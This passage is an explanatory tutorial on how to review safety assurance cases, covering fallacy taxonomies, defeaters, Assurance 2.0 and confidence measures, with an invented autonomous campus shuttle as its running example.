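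Strategies can hide claims too, and often the author only implies the claim, which makes it harder to spot.

### Checking the structure

In the second stage, the reviewer checks what SCSC calls well-formedness, looking for circular arguments, claims without support, evidence that no claim uses, and fragments that don't connect to the rest. These checks need little judgement, and software can do some of them.

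What counts as an error depends on how complete the safety case is meant to be. Four of the eight goals in the shuttle's first GSN diagram had no support. That is normal in a draft, and a reviewer could still usefully comment on the other four. If the developer had submitted the diagram for approval, the reviewer should have sent it back without reviewing it further.

Some circular arguments don't appear as loops in the diagram. Suppose the shuttle's testers threw out every run in which the detector missed a pedestrian, reasoning that a working detector would have seen the person, so a camera must have been faulty. Their report then shows no misses, but only because they assumed that the detector works, which is what they were trying to establish. A reviewer would find the problem only by reading how the testers selected their data.

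### Checking the explanation

In the third stage, expressive sufficiency, the reviewer checks whether the author has written down enough for someone else to follow the argument. Authors know their system better than reviewers do, so they tend to leave out steps that seem obvious to them.

In SCSC's example of a leap between claims, the top goal is that a factory press is acceptably safe to operate, and the only goal beneath it is that a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts. A reader can't tell why a cage makes the whole press safe. SCSC repairs the argument by adding a strategy that covers each operating hazard and an intermediate goal that the danger of trapped hands has been dealt with. The cage supports that goal well. The repair also shows that the cage does nothing about the other hazards, which need separate goals.

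An author can also appeal to evidence too soon. SCSC's example is the goal "Requirement 6.3 (Defence in Depth) has been met", with "Plant design" as its solution. The design may well meet the requirement, but the reader would have to study the whole plant to find out how. Before citing the design, the author should add goals that explain which of its features provide the defence.

The reviewer should ask the author to fill such gaps rather than fill them himself or herself. A reviewer who knows the field may supply a missing step without noticing, and two reviewers may supply different ones. For example, the shuttle's safety case did not state its strategy of multiplying two failure rates. A reviewer who assumed that the radar brake had been tested on the crossings the detector misses would have approved a false argument.

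### Criticising the reasoning

The fourth stage is the hardest because the reviewer has to judge whether the support is strong enough, using attributes such as coverage and relevance. The reviewer also has to look for facts that would contradict a claim or invalidate a step in the argument. If a step looks weak, SCSC advises reviewers to remember that the author may still have explained it badly.

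Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) tested how often such criticism finds a problem. They had studied failed systems, including an altitude warning system whose failure contributed to a major airline accident, and suspected from this work that safety arguments often contain fallacies, or errors of reasoning. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, they found eight public safety arguments and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could analyse.

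Two of the three cases were preliminary ones from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. One was for a plan to let aircraft fly with less vertical distance between them, and the other was for the safety of the member states' whole airspace. The third was for a radioactive waste store in the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland. Its argument was that the clay was stable enough for the store to meet its safety requirements for at least ten million years.

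Two of the researchers independently read each case and noted any reasoning that seemed faulty. They then compared notes and agreed on which objections identified real fallacies. They judged only the arguments, not the safety of the systems.

| Safety case | Material reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Distinct fallacies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
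| Opalinus Clay | 22 pages of text | 3, one later withdrawn | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

In the vertical separation case, the most common problem was a premise that didn't support its claim. For example, one claim was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Three of its four premises were only that somebody had specified parts of the training, which could be true even if the training was bad.

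The total of 29 makes this case look worse than it was, because 15 of the fallacies were the same inference repeated. Reviewer B marked every instance, while reviewer A marked the first few and ignored the rest. Counting that inference once leaves 15 different faults.

Both reviewers found the Opalinus Clay case the most convincing, but Greenwell and colleagues still criticise it for giving no evidence to support the claim that uncertainty was treated pessimistically.

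One of the whole-airspace arguments was that the airspace was safe because each geographic area was safe. Both reviewers objected that this left out what happens between areas, such as when one controller hands an aircraft over to another.

Three safety cases are too few to show how common fallacies are, especially as two were preliminary and the reviewers were testing their own hypothesis. But the reviewers agreed with each other strikingly little.

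### Why one reviewer is not enough

The two reviewers found 31 different faults in the three cases, counting the repeated inference once, but only five were found by both. Working alone, A would have missed seven of the 31 and B would have missed 19. Greenwell and colleagues suggest that A found a greater variety because A knew more about logic.

Even together, A and B probably missed some fallacies. In the whole-airspace case, B found four of A's ten. If B also found 40% of all the fallacies in the case, and B found eight, the total is about 20, six more than the two reviewers found together. The true number may be higher, because two reviewers are likely to notice the same obvious fallacies and miss the same subtle ones.

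A second reviewer can also correct the first one's mistakes. Reviewer A reported a fallacy in the Opalinus Clay case, but both reviewers later agreed that the reasoning was sound. Some disagreements are useful even if nobody settles them. In the vertical separation case, each reviewer found two passages misleading or ambiguous, but not the same two. If a phrase confuses one careful reader, the author should probably rewrite it.

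If a system could kill someone, at least two people, preferably with different knowledge, should review the case separately before comparing notes. The two reviewers in the study didn't need expert knowledge of air traffic or nuclear waste for their task, but an expert might have found dangers that they could not. If the university can afford only one reviewer for the shuttle, that person could at least read the case several times, looking for a different type of error each time.

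Reviewers also have biases. Confirmation bias worries Rushby most, and SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) describes several related biases. People may examine unwelcome evidence closely but accept welcome evidence without question. Someone who has worked on a case for years may dismiss a growing number of failures in service because they contradict an earlier calculation.

The guidance recommends asking colleagues "Why am I wrong?", because "Am I right?" tends to attract answers only from people who agree. It also points out that a well-made case can succeed even if it fails to support its top claim, since people need to know when a system isn't yet safe enough. A university that accepted this would put less pressure on the shuttle's reviewer to say yes.

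### Fallacies to look for

Greenwell and colleagues also compiled a list of fallacies for reviewers of safety arguments who may never have studied logic. They began with five general lists, the longest of which had 107 entries. They removed fallacies they thought unlikely in engineering, such as threats and appeals to emotion, and merged those that were nearly the same. They sorted the remaining 33 into eight groups by the kind of argument in which they occur, so a reviewer who reaches a page of statistics can go straight to the mathematical fallacies. The examples in this table are invented.

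| Group | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 2 | The author defines a "pedestrian" as a person the detector reports, so the detector never misses one |
| Diversionary arguments | 2 | The case has forty pages on the battery and one paragraph on the detector |
| Fallacious appeals | 6 | "Other universities use this detector" |
| Mathematical fallacies | 5 | "The brake worked in all 20 tests, so it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 crossings" |
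| Unsupported assertions | 3 | "Model C is as safe as Model B", with no comparison |
| Anecdotal arguments | 5 | "The shuttle stopped for the gardener's dog, so it stops for animals" |
| Omission of key evidence | 5 | The author leaves out a student's complaint about late braking |
| Linguistic fallacies | 5 | "Pedestrian" includes cyclists in one claim but not in the next |

Fallacious composition, in the omission group, means inferring a property of the whole from its parts without considering how they interact, as in the argument about Europe's airspace. The shuttle's developer would make the same mistake by testing detector-triggered braking and radar-triggered braking separately and concluding that they work together. The wheels might lock if both systems apply the brakes at once, so the developer needs a claim about the combination and a test of it.

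Omission of key evidence is also the name of a single fallacy, in which an otherwise complete argument lacks something it needs. It is hard to spot because nothing on the page is wrong. In the Opalinus Clay case, for instance, a panel of experts chose which uncertain scenarios to analyse. Greenwell and colleagues wanted the safety case to describe some of the rejected scenarios and explain why the panel rejected them, since one of them might have mattered.

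A reviewer can notice omissions by deciding what evidence a claim needs before reading what the author provides. Chowdhury gives developers similar advice and reports a case in which it worked. A template for safety cases about sending software updates to cars required certain messages to be encrypted or digitally signed. Chowdhury compared this requirement with sample code for Uptane, a system for such updates, and found that the car's main computer requested the time from a server in an unsigned, plain-text message, which an attacker could have altered. Someone who started with the code and checked whether it looked secure might easily have missed this.

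Arguing from ignorance means supporting a claim with the fact that nobody has shown it to be false. In Greenwell and colleagues' example, the author claims to have identified all credible hazards because there is no evidence of others, but doesn't mention looking for any. The same reasoning is acceptable if somebody has searched thoroughly and found nothing. The shuttle's developer hoped to support G2, the claim that the four groups include everyone, partly with a workshop where nobody identified a fifth group. A reviewer should therefore ask who attended and how they searched. The workshop would be decent evidence if people who run driverless vehicles had spent a week on it, but close to the fallacy if the developer's own staff had only talked for an hour.

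Pseudo-precision, one of the mathematical fallacies, usually means stating a figure more exactly than the data allow. Suppose detector-triggered braking fails twice in 30,000 crossings. The developer reports a failure rate of 0.00667%, or 1 in 15,000, which seems well below G4's limit of 1 in 10,000. But with only two failures, chance has a large effect on the result. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 120,000 to about 1 in 4,000, so the true rate could be more than twice the limit. The reviewer should ask for the number of failures and the confidence interval.

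The list has some odd gaps. Reviewer A found four hasty generalisations in the vertical separation case, but Greenwell and colleagues left this fallacy out because its definition covers most of the others. They also left out errors in purely deductive arguments because software can check those, but people often write deductive steps that no software checks. The shuttle case's author once allowed each of four groups the injury rate meant for all four combined, so a reviewer should check the arithmetic even though no entry on the list covers it.

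The study doesn't show whether reviewers find more faults with the list than without it. Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials with students and engineers to find out. Until there is evidence that the list helps, reviewers should use it as a set of reminders and not assume that an argument is sound because it contains none of the 33 errors listed.

### Hazards, completeness and copied arguments

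Most fallacies can occur in any subject, but Chowdhury, Wassyng and colleagues (2019) proposed criteria specifically for the structure and content of assurance cases. Chowdhury's thesis lists five criteria for structure: correct notation, traceability, robustness to change, ease of understanding, and efficiency (how much work the structure makes for its users). It lists seven for content: a convincing basis, rigour, the quality of the hazard analysis, completeness, repeated arguments, whether risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and confidence. For each criterion, Chowdhury describes what the developer should do and what an outside reviewer should check.

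The hazard analysis deserves particular attention, because the safety case will not address a hazard that nobody identified. The reviewer should check that the method suits the field, that the people who used it were qualified, and that they compared their results with any existing list, such as the infusion pump hazards published by the US Food and Drug Administration. An experienced reviewer who finds a hazard that the developer missed has good reason to trust the rest of the case less.

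Claims of completeness usually contain the word "all" or "every", and Chowdhury's advice on how to check them depends on what the word covers. Nobody can list all possible hazards, so a developer who claims to have found them all has to show how they searched, or respond to reasons for thinking the list is incomplete. Testers know what inputs a program can receive but can't try every combination, so the developer has to justify the choice of which combinations to test. If a claim covers all 12 stops on the ring road, the developer can check each one. When the developer offers no justification, Chowdhury considers it safest for the reviewer to question the claim.

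Copied arguments are risky because the author may not have reread each copy, and a reviewer with limited time may read only one. The reviewer should look for repeated passages and check that their assumptions hold for each hazard. For instance, a braking argument that works for people crossing ahead may fail for people stepping out from behind parked cars, because the shuttle has less time to stop.

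Chowdhury demonstrated the criteria in a simple case study and tried them on two outside safety cases, but one of those evaluations was preliminary and the other used only two of the criteria. Nobody has yet shown that different reviewers using the criteria would reach the same verdict.

### Auditing the evidence

The reviewer opens the reports last. By then, they know which claim each report has to support, so they can look for particular facts instead of reading everything.

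A reviewer should first check that the cited report exists and says what the author claims. The *Assurance Case Guidance* tells authors to examine the evidence itself rather than rely on the conclusions of whoever produced it, and a reviewer should do the same. If the summary of road test report T1 says that braking failed in fewer than 1 in 10,000 crossings, the reviewer should find the number of crossings and failures, and ask whether the testers left out any runs. They would discover the circular argument about faulty cameras this way. For evidence that won't fit in a file, such as a warning label on a machine, SCSC suggests a record of an inspection.

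Next, the reviewer should ask who produced the evidence and who checked it. Skill and experience matter most when people did the work by hand, as with labels on test images. DO-178C requires independent review for the most critical airliner software. The more errors a reviewer finds in the first ten pages of a hundred-page report, the less reason they have to trust the rest.

If a tool produced the evidence, the reviewer should ask whether anyone has qualified it, meaning shown that it is reliable enough for this job. DO-178C distinguishes between tools whose output becomes part of the finished product and tools that only help with development. A compiler, which turns the shuttle's source code into the program that runs, could put a fault into the vehicle, while a program that counts missed pedestrians could only hide one by counting wrongly. The reviewer could check the counting program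 by hand-counting the missed pedestrians in a sample of the recordings.

The evidence must also apply to the version of the system and the conditions that the claim covers. According to SCSC, authors should keep evidence under configuration control, which means recording exactly which version of each item is current. If the tests differ from the claim, for example because they used an earlier release, the difference needs a justification.

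A reviewer who finds unfavourable evidence should not let the author simply remove it. According to the guidance, the author must either show that the claim is valid despite the evidence or change the claim. If the claim changes, the reviewer returns to the fourth stage.

### A short checklist, tried on the shuttle

Suppose the developer now completes the branch about people waiting at stops. The definitions document, D1, counts people as waiting only if they are standing behind the barrier at a stop. The branch contains two deliberate faults.

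```
G7  The shuttle will seriously injure fewer than 0.25 people
    waiting at stops per 10 million km

    G9  The shuttle cannot reach people waiting at stops
        while it is moving
        (C2  The barriers can halt the shuttle at 10 km/h)

        G10  The shuttle passes every stop at no more than 10 km/h
             Sn3  Speed log T3, section 2
```

| Stage | Questions | Result for this branch |
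|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Can I explain the argument in my own words? Does each box contain the right kind of statement? | C2 is a claim that supports G9, not context |
| Structure | Does every claim lead to evidence? Are there any loops or loose fragments? | If C2 becomes a goal, it has no evidence |
| Explanation | Is it clear why each step works and what its terms mean? | Yes: the shuttle moves too slowly to break through a barrier |
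| Reasoning | Could the lower claims be true and the higher one false? Has the author left anything out? | Not for people behind a barrier, but someone standing beside one may belong to no group, which is a problem for G2 |
| Evidence | Does it exist? Who produced it, and with what tool? Does it concern this version? | T3 exists, and an independent engineer checked the speed recorder, but the log covers release 3.1 |

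The reviewer finds the first planted fault, C2, at the comprehension stage. A structural check alone would have missed it, because every goal in the branch as drawn leads to evidence and GSN doesn't require evidence for context. The developer should turn C2 into a goal and support it with a crash test of the barrier, using a shuttle carrying its full passenger weight. The reviewer can continue in the meantime, because the author's meaning is obvious.

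The other planted fault is that the speed log comes from release 3.1. G1 is about release 3.2, so the log doesn't directly support the argument. The diagram doesn't show which release the log came from, so the reviewer has to open the log to find out. The repair may be easy. If the developer changed only the detector between the two releases, they could show that the speed-control software is identical and that it takes the limit at each stop from a map, not from the detector. Otherwise they need to record the speeds again.

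## How are doubts about an argument recorded and answered?

In the last check of the shuttle's case, the reviewer found that a speed log covered the wrong software release. If the reviewer mentions this only in an email, the next reader may never hear of it, or may raise it again after the developer has dealt with it. Several methods therefore record doubts in the safety case itself. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a stated reason to doubt a claim, an argument step or an item of evidence.

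### Three kinds of defeater

*Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) distinguishes three kinds of defeater, or reason for doubt. A rebutting defeater implies that the claim is false. An undercutting defeater implies that the claim could be false even if everything offered in support of it is true. An undermining defeater gives a reason not to trust the evidence.

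SCSC's example, which concludes that the driver travelling at 80 mph is breaking the speed limit, can illustrate all three. An undercutting defeater would be that the car is on a private road. The driver may still be breaking a limit set by the owner, but the speed alone no longer shows it. A rebutting defeater would be that the road has no speed limit. An undermining defeater would be that the speed camera was faulty, in which case the driver may well have been speeding but nobody has evidence of it.

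The table gives one example of each for G4, the claim that detector-triggered braking fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 crossings. The evidence for G4 is road test report T1.

| Kind | Defeater | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | In service, braking failed in 12 of 40,000 crossings | Improve the detector |
| Undercutting | T1 is accurate, but the testers drove only in July, when the sun is high | Test again in March |
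| Undermining | The program that counted failures for T1 overlooked some | Recount them from the recordings |

Engineers don't always agree on how to label a doubt. Goodenough and colleagues class test results from the wrong version of a system as undermining, while Bloomfield and Rushby treat nearly the same fault as undercutting. SCSC uses "rebuttal" and "undercutting" in different senses in two parts of its standard, and promises to fix this in the next edition. The labels are still useful as prompts, because someone who has thought only of ways the claim could be false may not have asked whether the test equipment worked.

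### Removing doubts one by one

In eliminative argumentation, the author lists reasons to doubt a claim and then tries to remove each one, whereas most safety arguments give reasons to believe the claim. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that people could establish a scientific theory by refuting the reasons it might be false. Goodenough and colleagues applied it to assurance cases.

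BlackBerry QNX, which makes operating systems for cars, is one of the companies that use the method. Its paper *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes asking engineers to argue that a system is unsafe, so that confirmation bias leads them to look for evidence of danger. This is the company's own account, but the reasoning is plausible.

Goodenough and colleagues measure progress by counting how many of the identified doubts the author has removed. In their example, a program has four blocks of code, and the claim is that no block contains an error so bad that the program fails whenever it reaches that block. Each block has one rebutting defeater, which is the doubt that the block contains such an error. One successful test runs through three of the blocks and so removes three of the four doubts.

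If three of the four doubts raised about a claim have been answered, this can be written as 3/4. The fraction doesn't mean that the claim has a 75% probability of being true, which needs other methods to estimate. Similarly, 2/4 can't be simplified to 1/2, because that would hide how many doubts remain.

The count also depends on how the author divides up the argument. The same small program has only two routes from start to finish, and the test follows one of them. An author who argued by routes would have removed one of two doubts, even though the test is the same and the same block is still untested. Goodenough and colleagues therefore say that nobody should compare counts from different arguments.

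They also point out that some defeaters are more likely or more important than others, which a simple count doesn't reflect. Removing nine doubts out of ten can therefore leave a worse argument than removing five out of ten. Suppose one developer has removed nine minor doubts about the shuttle's two braking systems, such as whether the testers rounded distances correctly. The remaining doubt is that nobody has tested the radar in the crossings that the detector misses. As shown earlier, that gap could hide five serious injuries per 10 million kilometres. A second developer who has removed that doubt and four other serious ones, and has five questions about rounding left, has a much better argument.

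The count can also reward the wrong behaviour. A developer who has removed all five known doubts and then looks for more may find a sixth, which lowers the score from 5/5 to 5/6. Another developer can raise a score by inventing trivial doubts and removing them. The list of doubts is more useful than the count because the team can use it to decide what to work on next.

Some doubts turn out to be justified. If a system sometimes fails in the cold, Goodenough and colleagues see only two choices: fix it, or change the claim so that the failure no longer matters, for example by telling users not to run the system below freezing.

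### Refute, repair or accept

Assurance 2.0 keeps the usual positive argument and attaches defeaters to it. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains that anyone can attach a doubt to any part of the argument, even a vague feeling that something is missing. Somebody must later investigate the doubt and either dismiss it or sharpen it into a specific defeater with its own small argument.

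Suppose a student complains that the shuttle braked late for her. She was wearing a long coat, so the reviewer attaches a defeater, X1, to G4: "The detector recognises people in long coats too late." Assume that every other claim in the case has good support. The case now looks like this:

```
G1  Fewer than one serious injury per 10 million km      UNSUPPORTED

    G3  Fewer than 0.25 of these to people crossing      UNSUPPORTED
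        ahead

        G4  Detector-triggered braking fails in fewer    UNSUPPORTED
            than 1 in 10,000 crossings
            X1  The detector recognises people in
                long coats too late                      OPEN

        G5  Radar-triggered braking fails in fewer       supported
            than 1 in 1,000 of the crossings in which
            detector-triggered braking fails

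    G2, G6, G7 and G8                                    supported
```

One open defeater near the bottom of the argument has removed the support for the top claim, because every step is required to be deductive. G1 needs G3, and G3 needs both G4 and G5, so a doubt about G4 leaves G3 and therefore G1 unsupported, even if nobody has yet looked into it.

The claims are unsupported rather than false. Even if the developer confirms X1, people in long coats may be so rare that G4 is still true. In Assurance 2.0, a claim becomes false only if evidence contradicts it or someone establishes its exact negation.

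The developer can respond to X1 in three ways. The first is to refute it. For example, the shuttle's recordings might show that it began braking at the usual distance and that the student was looking at her phone until the shuttle was close. G4, G3 and G1 then regain their support. The developer can keep X1 and its refutation in the case as a comment, so that anyone who later has the same doubt about coats can read the answer.

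If the recordings confirm the complaint, the developer has to change the system, the argument or both. Retraining the detector would require new tests and a new release. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend keeping a note of the original problem in this case too, because the repaired argument may not show why the developer changed it.

A partial answer to a doubt doesn't resolve it. In an example from Bloomfield and colleagues, an electrician claims that a new light is in order because the bulb, the switch and the wiring all work. Somebody objects that any of them might soon fail. The electrician can show that the bulb is a long-lasting LED but offers no evidence that the switch or the wiring will last, so the objection stands and the claim remains unsupported.

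The third response is to accept the defeater as a residual doubt. The developer must assess how likely the problem is and how much harm it could do, and explain why that risk is tolerable. For example, lightning might disable both braking systems at once. If this happens less than once in a billion kilometres and seriously injures one person each time, it adds less than 0.01 injuries per 10 million kilometres. That seems acceptable, provided that the total injury rate stays within the limit in G1.

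The assessment is necessary because some doubts look smaller than they are. Suppose nobody has tested the detector on people in fancy dress, and the university holds one costume parade a year. If the parade produces 40 crossings and the detector misses every costume, a radar failure rate of 1 in 1,000 gives 0.04 expected collisions. G3 allows fewer than 0.001 serious injuries over the roughly 36,800 km the shuttle drives in a season, so the parade alone could reach about 40 times that limit. The developer should test the detector on costumes or not run the shuttle that day.

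Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts by their source: a gap in the logic, weak evidence, or a step that is valid but doesn't suit how people will use the system. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds doubts about the outside world, which the developer can't control. Monitoring the system after its release is one way to manage these doubts.

### Challenges in GSN

GSN has a "dialectic extension" for the same purpose. An author or reviewer draws a "challenges" arrow from a counter-argument or item of contrary evidence to any element or arrow in the diagram. If the challenge succeeds, a large cross marks its target as defeated. Somebody may then challenge the challenge, and if that succeeds, the original target loses its cross.

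A challenge has to point to the part of the argument it disputes. SCSC warns that people often attack a good item of evidence when they actually object to the conclusion drawn from it. In the table above, the doubt about testing only in July is an objection to the step from T1 to G4, so the arrow should point to that step and not to T1.

GSN treats several goals under one claim as a single step, so a reviewer can challenge that step only by challenging a strategy. For example, a reviewer would have had to draw the missing strategy in the shuttle's first diagram before objecting to the multiplication there.

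SCSC differs most from Assurance 2.0 in how far a defeat spreads, which SCSC leaves to expert judgement. In its example, separate arguments about the product, the development process and field experience support one claim. If the argument from field experience fails, an expert may decide that the other two still support the claim, though less strongly. In Assurance 2.0, the claim would be unsupported until somebody rewrote the argument.

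SCSC's approach is more realistic when the supporting arguments overlap, but it lets a team that wants to finish decide that a defeat is only local. The strict rule is easier to check but also easier to abuse, since one frivolous doubt can hold up the whole case, though answering such a doubt takes little time. For a system that could kill someone, the strict rule seems better. A team using SCSC's approach should at least record why it judged a defeat to be local, as the standard suggests.

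### The counter-case

A counter-case is an assurance case for the opposite of the top claim. The top claim of the shuttle's counter-case would be "The shuttle will seriously injure at least one person per 10 million km in service conditions".

A counter-case is easier to complete than a safety case because it needs only one good line of argument, while the safety case's developer has to answer every one. The counter-case's author might argue that both braking systems often fail to detect crouching children, that passengers often fall when the emergency brake triggers, or that the shuttle often hits people standing beside the barriers at stops.

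In their templates for autonomous systems, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend using a counter-case to find sources of doubt. They also held two workshops where people from the Ministry of Defence and its research laboratory, along with outside experts from the United States and Germany, looked for defeaters in the templates.

It makes sense to assign the job of building the counter-case to people who didn't write the safety case and who will get credit if they succeed. If they search thoroughly and fail to build a convincing one, that is some evidence for the top claim.

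### What kinds of doubt turn up

People usually rely on their own experience to find defeaters. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues wrote *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) to give them a checklist. They searched papers from 2004 to 2024 for published safety arguments that included defeaters, and added arguments of their own about small drones. This gave them six safety arguments from ten papers. Two researchers independently labelled each defeater, and the team grouped the labels into seven categories. The drone examples below are theirs, and the shuttle examples are invented.

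| Category | Drone | Shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | It receives a signal on the ground, so it will receive one in the air | The detector recognises standing people, so it will recognise crouching ones |
| Context | Strong wind drains the battery | Mud on the road lengthens the stopping distance |
| Validity of evidence | The training data for a wind model left out gusts around tall buildings | The training images include few wheelchairs |
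| Requirements | The interference detector is not sensitive enough | Nobody specified how far away the detector must recognise a child |
| Structure | There is no backup transmitter | The cameras and the radar share a power supply |
| Adversarial | Somebody jams the radio link | A student wears a shirt printed to confuse the detector |
| Uncertainty | Random turbulence defeats the system for avoiding obstacles | Nobody knows how often people cross in March |

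Six arguments are too few to show which kinds of defeater are common. Gohar and colleagues often found partial assurance cases that mentioned no defeaters, which suggests that many authors either don't look for them or don't publish them. Gohar and colleagues also acknowledge that the categories overlap. For instance, the shared power supply is both a structural fault and a reason to doubt the logic of multiplying two failure rates.

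Some entries in Gohar and colleagues' taxonomy need care. A hundred successful flights are real, if weak, evidence of safety, but the taxonomy gives "it has flown successfully in the last 100 flights" as an example of the gambler's fallacy, the belief that past random events change the odds of the next one. Gohar and colleagues have tried the taxonomy on one of their own cases, about a system that authorises drone flights, and have left tests with other users for later.

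### Writing a doubt down properly

Recording a defeater in one line, such as "Detector slow with coats?", saves time at first. But somebody who reads it two years later won't know who raised it, which release it concerned or whether anyone answered it, and will have to spend time finding out.

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording defeaters. The researchers surveyed 46 papers, including some on documenting AI models and data sets, and derived 16 items that a record should contain. These are grouped under six questions: what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who examined it, when it arises, where in the system it applies, and how the developer will deal with it. The card also has a version number and a status, such as open, mitigated or residual.

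One of the two worked examples is about a drone that must detect and avoid other aircraft when its pilot can't see it. The safety argument relied on the assumption that combining several sensors makes detection more reliable. The card records that when the sensors disagree, the drone may switch back and forth between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. In two of eight test flights, the drone took evasive action more than 1.5 seconds late. The "why" section explains that the assumption is faulty because combining badly calibrated sensors can make the errors worse.

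The remedy on the card is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun. This should reduce glare, but the problem description also includes radar clutter and partly hidden obstacles, which the remedy does not address. The card lists some remaining risk of missed aircraft, and its status is still open. A reader can notice the mismatch because the problem and the remedy are on the same page, which is a fair argument for using cards.

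Gohar and colleagues' second example concerns a circuit made of DNA, and they have published twelve more cards covering seven systems. While preparing these cards, they found that several defeaters in the literature amounted to little more than "unless it doesn't work". A card requires its writer to state when and where the failure happens, which makes it hard to leave a defeater that vague.

Nobody has yet tested whether teams that use cards find more problems or resolve them better. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer carefully fills in cards for minor doubts and leaves out the serious ones. A large number of cards could then mislead a reviewer as easily as a high count of removed doubts.

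### When to stop

Each of these methods has an answer to the objection that doubts never end. For example, someone can always ask whether the test equipment was faulty, then whether the equipment that checked it was faulty, and so on.

In eliminative argumentation, the author stops when no identified doubt remains. Goodenough and colleagues accept that nobody can identify every defeater, and ask for as many as is reasonable and practicable. A branch can end sooner at a step whose conclusion merely restates its premise, because there is nothing in that step to undercut. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024), which tests whether a language model can suggest defeaters, describes marking such a step "Is OK". This prevents some pointless questions, but an author who thinks of fewer doubts will still finish sooner.

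SCSC recommends following a systematic process to completion, using expert judgement. This is sensible but gives reviewers little help in deciding whether the process is complete.

Assurance 2.0 applies two tests to a case. The first is that the case must be "closed", meaning that every claim has support and someone has refuted or accepted every defeater. Software can check this. The second is that the argument must be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change its conclusion. Unnoticed or ignored doubts violate this second test, but known residual doubts don't, because somebody has examined them and made a decision.

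Developers need to answer only credible doubts, which keeps the questions from going on endlessly. They needn't answer the suggestion that every engineer on the project lied, unless there is some reason to think so. But people will disagree about what is credible, and those who want the shuttle running will tend to demand more before they count a doubt as credible. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that even a judgement of indefeasibility may rest on a hazard analysis, which can never be perfect.

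In practice, the test for a closed case can't distinguish a step that nobody has read from one that five experts have approved, because the software for Assurance 2.0 treats each argument step as sound unless somebody attaches a defeater to it. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer this default to having reviewers tick a box for every step, because a defeater records the reason for an objection. A team using this method should also record who examined each step.

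None of these rules is adequate alone, because a team can use them to check whether it has dealt with the doubts on its list but not whether the list is long enough. To judge that, the team can have two people search separately and estimate the total number of doubts from their overlap, as with the two reviewers of the European airspace case. If one finds 12 serious doubts, the other finds 10, and 8 are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15, and together they have found 14. If only 3 are the same, the estimate is 40 and they have found 19, so it is much too early to stop. These estimates tend to be too low, so a small overlap is a stronger reason to continue than a large overlap is to stop.

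The university could set its rule for the shuttle before anyone starts searching. The rule could require two separate searches and a counter-case by outsiders, with more searching until a new round finds nothing that would change the decision. The university should also list the events that will reopen the search, such as a new software release, a new bus stop or another complaint about late braking.

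## Can confidence in the conclusion be calculated?

After a team stops searching for doubts, it still has to tell the university how far to trust G1, the claim that the shuttle will seriously injure fewer than one person per 10 million kilometres. Answering 14 out of 15 doubts does not give the probability that G1 is true, so researchers have proposed many ways to calculate it.

The injury rate in G1 differs from the confidence in G1. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* explains the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and is right 95% of the time. The 95% describes the forecasting rather than the weather, just as confidence describes how strongly the argument justifies believing G1.

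Bloomfield and Rushby give one example in favour of numbers and one against. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision makers understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers were seriously worried about how the rocket seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

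### Giving the reasons in words

Hawkins, Kelly, Knight and Graydon proposed a method without numbers in 2011. As Diemert and colleagues describe it, the safety case author writes a main argument that the system is safe and a separate but connected confidence argument with reasons to believe the main one. The author marks where part of the confidence argument applies by drawing a small shaded rectangle, called an assurance claim point, on a link in the main GSN diagram.

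The shuttle's safety case might have a rectangle on the link between track test report T2 and the claim about radar-triggered braking. The confidence argument for that link would be that the dummies reflect radar as people do and that the instruments would have recorded any failure. Managers could then read only the short main argument, and the assessor could read both.

The explanations contain much the same information as side claims in CAE, but they are easier to overlook because they are kept elsewhere. The author chooses which links need explaining, and one who saw nothing wrong with multiplying two failure rates might not have marked that link. It would be safer to mark every link and let the author write "obvious" where that is true.

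An assessor can use written reasons to decide what to question, but not to work out how much doubt is left overall. Two people can read the same confidence argument and disagree about whether it is enough.

### Weighing one item of evidence

A calculation has to start with the evidence. The score that Bloomfield and Rushby describe for testing whether evidence is relevant is one of several confirmation measures. Another, Good's measure, uses the same two probabilities:

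```
log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]
```

P(E | C) is the probability of the evidence E if the claim C is true. The ratio in brackets is the factor by which the evidence should multiply the odds on the claim. With logarithms to base 10, a score of 1 means the evidence makes the odds ten times higher, 0 means it leaves them unchanged, and a negative score means it lowers them.

Suppose the shuttle's radar brake is either good, failing in 1 in 10,000 crossings, or bad, failing in 1 in 1,000. A good brake would pass all 5,000 track tests with probability 0.61, and a bad one with probability 0.0067. The ratio of these probabilities is about 90, and the score is nearly 2. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely before the tests should now be about 99% confident that the brake is good, at least on the track.

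Good's measure is useful because a final probability can be high even when the evidence contributed little to it. In an example with invented figures, Bloomfield and Rushby give a program a 98.5% chance of being correct before testing and a 99.5% chance after it passes the tests. But an incorrect program would pass 33% of the time, so Good's measure is only 0.47. If the developer starts testing only once the specification is judged easy to test against, an incorrect program would pass 13% of the time and the measure rises to 0.87.

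Once assessors accept the evidence, they use the final probability, P(C | E), in later calculations. They have to decide for themselves what score is high enough.

### Three ways to represent uncertainty

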